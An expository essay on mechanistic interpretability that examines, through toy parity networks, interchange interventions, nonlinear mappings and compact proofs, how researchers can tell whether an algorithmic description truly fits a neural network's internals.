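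Editing a model's written steps can distinguish some of these possibilities. Suppose a model tracking the cups has written BAC and BCA, and a researcher replaces BCA with CBA before it continues. If the model relies on what it has written, it will apply the last two moves to CBA and answer CAB. If it still answers BAC, it has worked out the arrangement from the original moves, not by following its written steps.

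## When an algorithmic description of a network is true

Editing a model's written steps can show whether the model depends on them, something its answer alone can't reveal. Descriptions of a network's internals need the same kind of test. "It carries digits" and "it estimates the sum" both predict that a network will answer 95 to 36 + 59. If predicting answers were enough to make a description true, both would be true of any network that adds correctly, and no experiment could decide between a clean algorithm and a collection of heuristics. The evidence can settle the dispute only if a description can predict every output and still be wrong about the network.

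### Two networks that compute parity

A function with three inputs is enough to show that this can happen. Parity is 1 if an odd number of the inputs a, b and c are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a researcher proposes that a network computes it like this:

1. Work out p, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same.
2. Answer 1 if p and c differ and 0 if they are the same.

She has two networks to compare with this algorithm. Both use units that turn negative totals into zero, written here as [ ]₊. The pairing network computes

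u₁ = [a − b]₊ and u₂ = [b − a]₊

output = [u₁ + u₂ − c]₊ + [c − u₁ − u₂]₊

The counting network has a single hidden layer, in which every unit adds up all three inputs:

h₁ = [a + b + c]₊, h₂ = [a + b + c − 1]₊, h₃ = [a + b + c − 2]₊

output = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃

Both networks give the right answer for all eight inputs, so the proposed algorithm predicts their outputs perfectly. To find out whether it also describes how they work, she can use the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents partly as a protection against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

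The usual test of an algorithmic description is an interchange intervention, which uses activation patching to check the algorithm's prediction of the network's output. The researcher picks a base input and a source input. She runs the algorithm on the base but sets an intermediate variable, p, to the value it has for the source. Then she runs the network on the base, replacing the activations that she thinks hold p with those from a run on the source. If the description is true, the two outputs should agree.

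Let the base be a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 and the source be a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. For the source, p is 1. Combined with c = 1 from the base, this should change the answer from 1 to 0:

| | Answer to the base | Predicted answer after copying p | Actual answer after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting network | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the pairing network, u₁ and u₂ hold p, and copying them has the effect the algorithm predicts. In the counting network, the base and source inputs each contain a single 1, so they produce identical activations, and copying any hidden unit changes nothing. The algorithm is therefore a false description of the counting network, even though it predicts all of that network's answers.

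There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the outputs agree. The pairing network scores 64 out of 64. The counting network scores 32 if the researcher copies its whole hidden layer, which is no better than guessing.

A perfect score is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than a failure is against it. The hypothesis that the counting network's hidden layer holds the number of 1s passes all 64 tests, but so does the hypothesis that the layer holds only whether that number is odd. Both pass because copying the whole layer transfers the answer, whatever the layer represents.

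### How many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask how often several explanations of one network pass the tests that researchers use. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, when it is the only one that passes. They distinguish two ways of searching for explanations. The where-then-what strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. The what-then-where strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that behave like its variables.

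Their first network had two hidden layers of three units and had learned to tell whether two inputs differ. It was small enough for them to try every possible circuit:

| What they searched for | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits that give every right answer on their own | 85 |
| Consistent readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Mappings for two candidate algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy | 159, including some for each algorithm |

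They then trained many more networks on simple logic functions. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

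These totals make the explanations seem to disagree more than they do. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas, out of 56 candidates, that passed. Two of them, "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "not (both are 1 or neither is)", use the same units and differ only in whether a unit's activity counts as a yes or a no. The other two add redundant steps. All four depend on whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are.

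Some of the interpretations of the circuit differ only about states the network never enters. In one pair, the interpretations of the output unit differ only when both units feeding it represent 0, which none of the four possible inputs produces. Forcing the network into that state might distinguish them, but the result would matter little to someone who only wants to know how the network handles real inputs.

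There is also real ambiguity. Two different units passed as the location of "at least one input is 1", so the test couldn't determine which of them the network relies on. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either. But every candidate in these experiments was a short logical formula, so the results don't show that one network can pass both as a clean algorithm and as a collection of heuristics, which would make the dispute much harder to settle.

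### Mappings that do the work themselves

The mapping between activations and variables poses a more serious problem. In the pairing network, the mapping was u₁ + u₂. In a large network, features share units, so researchers train a mapping to find the variable. The mapping rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, a few of which should hold the variable. Researchers swap those few between two runs, then convert the list back into activations. A linear mapping can do little more than rotate the activations, but a nonlinear one can itself be a neural network.

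*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, almost any network can be matched perfectly to almost any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are that each layer gives different activations for different inputs, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough mapping can work out what the algorithm would answer after a variable's value is swapped for its value on another input, and return activations that make the network give that answer.

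The counting network doesn't meet the first condition. It gives the same activations for 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0, so no mapping, however complicated, could recover p from them. That is why one interchange was enough to refute the algorithm. Large language models discard much less information. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct if we ignore rounding.

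They also trained such mappings on a task of completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear mapping, this algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the algorithm.

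Restricting researchers to linear mappings removes most of this freedom. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as it should if the mapping finds something the model learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task itself. Linear mappings can also miss information that a model contains. Othello-GPT contains the colour of every disc, but only as the product of two features, so a linear probe doesn't find it.

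The alternatives include measuring how complex a mapping must be to reach a given score and, especially useful, checking whether it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its interchange accuracy was low. A researcher can also train the same kind of mapping on a copy of the network with random weights, as others did with probes on Othello-GPT and Leela. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy equally well, the score is not evidence of what training produced.

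### Explanations that shorten a proof

Another test, which doesn't need a trained mapping, is whether an explanation of a network shortens the proof that it performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that someone who understands a network should be able to prove this without trying every input.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no multi-layer perceptron. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. At that ratio, if the input is 60 and three 59s, the 60 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

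There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy over all of them was 99.92%, and the proofs differed in how much of this they could guarantee:

| Proof | Computation needed (basic operations) | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the paths through the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

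The middle proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, which is enough for this design. It takes about four million times less computation than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. The shortest proof also relies on the fact that a number's size almost entirely determines how much attention it gets.

If an explanation leaves out part of the network, such as some small weights, the proof must allow for the largest error that part could cause. This makes the guarantee sensitive to errors in the explanation. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually better for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it scores an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

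A weak guarantee, though, can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof. The same doubt arose with the coset explanation of networks that combine shuffles. Some of the shortest proofs for the four-number task guaranteed almost nothing, although the explanation behind them was essentially right.

The method also becomes harder to use when small errors add up. Suppose 30 unexplained parts can each move a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case they move it by 3, but if they are independent, they typically move it by about 0.1 × √30, or 0.55. A network whose right answer leads by 1 would then nearly always be correct, but a proof that allows for the worst case would fail. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. They studied only one-layer networks on a toy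 task, and errors have more chances to build up in networks with more layers.

A bag of heuristics gets its answer by combining many small contributions that mostly agree, and a worst-case proof of accuracy can make little use of agreement that isn't guaranteed. Networks with clean algorithms will therefore tend to get better guarantees than equally accurate networks with heuristics. A good guarantee is strong evidence for a compact description, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it.

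### Grain and function

Before applying any of these tests, a researcher must choose which parts of the network to describe. In the pairing network, one unit is active only when a is 1 and b is 0, and another only when b is 1 and a is 0. It is accurate to describe the units separately, as two narrow rules that each cover a special case, or together, as one general step that checks whether a and b differ.

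McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argues that Marr's scheme hides choices of this kind because it treats two different changes as one. One is a change of grain, in which we break a part into smaller parts. The other is a change of function, in which we describe the same part by its role in a larger system. For example, a carburettor valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, though its size is the same. Marr's step from the computational level to the algorithmic level changes both grain and function. McClamrock proposes that a system can have any number of algorithmic levels, and that we have to discover how many each system has. At each level, we can ask what the procedure is, what it contributes to the whole, and how its basic steps are carried out.

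This explains several apparent contradictions about trained networks. Othello-GPT's rules for square C4 are heuristics at the level of single neurons, but at a coarser level the network computes the board state and then uses it to find legal moves. Conversely, a clean procedure for tracking cups can rely on a memorised table for each single move. Whether induction heads count as a clean algorithm or a heuristic depends on the task assigned to them, not on the size of the parts.

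But if a description could be as coarse as we liked, any set of heuristics could be called an algorithm. McClamrock requires a coarse description to be close enough to the system's real behaviour under normal working conditions. His example is an adding device that makes overflow errors. If they occur only for gigantic numbers, "it adds" is a good description, but if they start above 7, it probably isn't. He doubts that there is a general rule for how close the description must be.

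The second condition is that later parts of the network respond only to the combined result of a set of heuristics, and not to which heuristics produced it. If so, the set counts as one step of a larger algorithm. Interchange interventions can test this. Editing Othello-GPT's representation of who owns a disc changes the predicted moves as the rules require, so "the state of the board" meets the condition. If a network's late neurons each relied on a separate estimate of a sum, there would be no single result to edit, and "it computes the sum" would not accurately describe an intermediate step, however often the final answer was right.

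Studying a system at the wrong level of detail can hide the program it runs. In a 2017 study, Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors and found that some were essential to only one of three video games. These transistors do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that they specialise in that game.

One can object that the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network. Engineers design processors so that the same few parts serve every program, so linking a part to a behaviour reveals unusually little. An argument McClamrock made long before the study suggests another objection. Someone who takes a computer for a radio transmitter will concentrate on the noise from its switching circuits and ignore the difference between 0s and 1s. Finding the relevant parts usually takes some idea of what the system is for, and disabling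 transistors without such an idea is a weak method. A researcher who guessed that a group of transistors stored the player's score could copy their state from one game into another and see whether the score changed. The study therefore counts against one way of testing a machine, but it gives no reason to think there is no fact about which program the machine runs.

### One explanation or several

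Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is such a fact about trained networks. They hold that a network that generalizes contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over its learned representations, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. The parity algorithm is behaviourally faithful to both small networks but explanatorily faithful only to the pairing network.

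Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with a version of the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least approximately true. Similarly, a network that does well on new inputs has presumably captured some real structure. This is plausible, but a large set of overlapping heuristics also captures real structure, so the argument doesn't favour clean algorithms. The structure also doesn't have to be the one a scientist would name. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of having learned the law of gravity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly accept this, saying that a network's internal explanation may sometimes be memorised answers or a bag of faulty heuristics.

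Their definition also faces the problem of mappings. Judging whether a step "closely matches" an activation requires a way to translate between the two and a measure of closeness, and Sutter and colleagues showed how easily a permissive translation can produce a match. Even if an internal explanation exists, people might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they can, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism, but they don't argue for it.

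Pluralists doubt that researchers should expect a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. They also describe a pragmatic position, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. When critics showed that an intervention could work by activating a normally dormant pathway, researchers defended the resulting explanation partly on the grounds that it still let them predict and control the model's behaviour.

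That reply is adequate for steering a model but not for explaining what the model does without intervention, because a dormant pathway plays no part in that behavior.

The two views are closer than they look. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what it is for, and they endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at some chosen precision. A researcher's purposes can therefore determine the level of detail and the acceptable error. Once she has chosen those, whether copying u₁ and u₂ changes the answer from 1 to 0 no longer depends on her purposes. Two descriptions conflict only if they predict different results for some intervention at the same level of detail. If they make the same predictions for every input and intervention, as the two formulations of mechanics do, she can use whichever is more convenient.

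### A standard for comparing descriptions

To find out whether a network carries digits or uses a collection of heuristics, a researcher should therefore first state the range of inputs, the level of detail, and how much error she will tolerate. She can then compare the rival descriptions in four ways.

The easiest way to compare descriptions of a network is by how often each one mispredicts its answers, including the wrong ones. If a network gets 3% of sums wrong, a correct algorithm for addition will mispredict its answers to those sums.

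She should combine this error rate with the length of the description, because a longer list of rules can always fit more cases. She could, for example, add one line to the description for each of the network's answers that it mispredicts. Suppose that, over the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, carrying takes 10 lines to describe and mispredicts 500 answers, while a set of 200 one-line heuristics mispredicts 100. The totals are 510 and 300 lines, so the heuristics describe this network more compactly, even though carrying is more elegant. If carrying mispredicted only 50 answers, its total would be 60 lines, and it would be by far the more compact description.

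Both comparisons use only outputs, so they can't expose a false description like the parity algorithm in the counting network. She needs interventions for that, preferably on pairs of inputs for which the rival descriptions predict different results. If she has to train a mapping, she should test it on inputs she didn't use to train it and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. A description that scores 95% on the trained network and 50% on the untrained one has much better support than one that scores 99% on both.

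The most demanding way to compare descriptions is to predict new failures before looking for them, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuit for closing brackets. Carrying and estimating lead to different mistakes, so a researcher can list the errors expected from each, test the network on a few thousand sums that neither description was fitted to, and count how often each error occurs.
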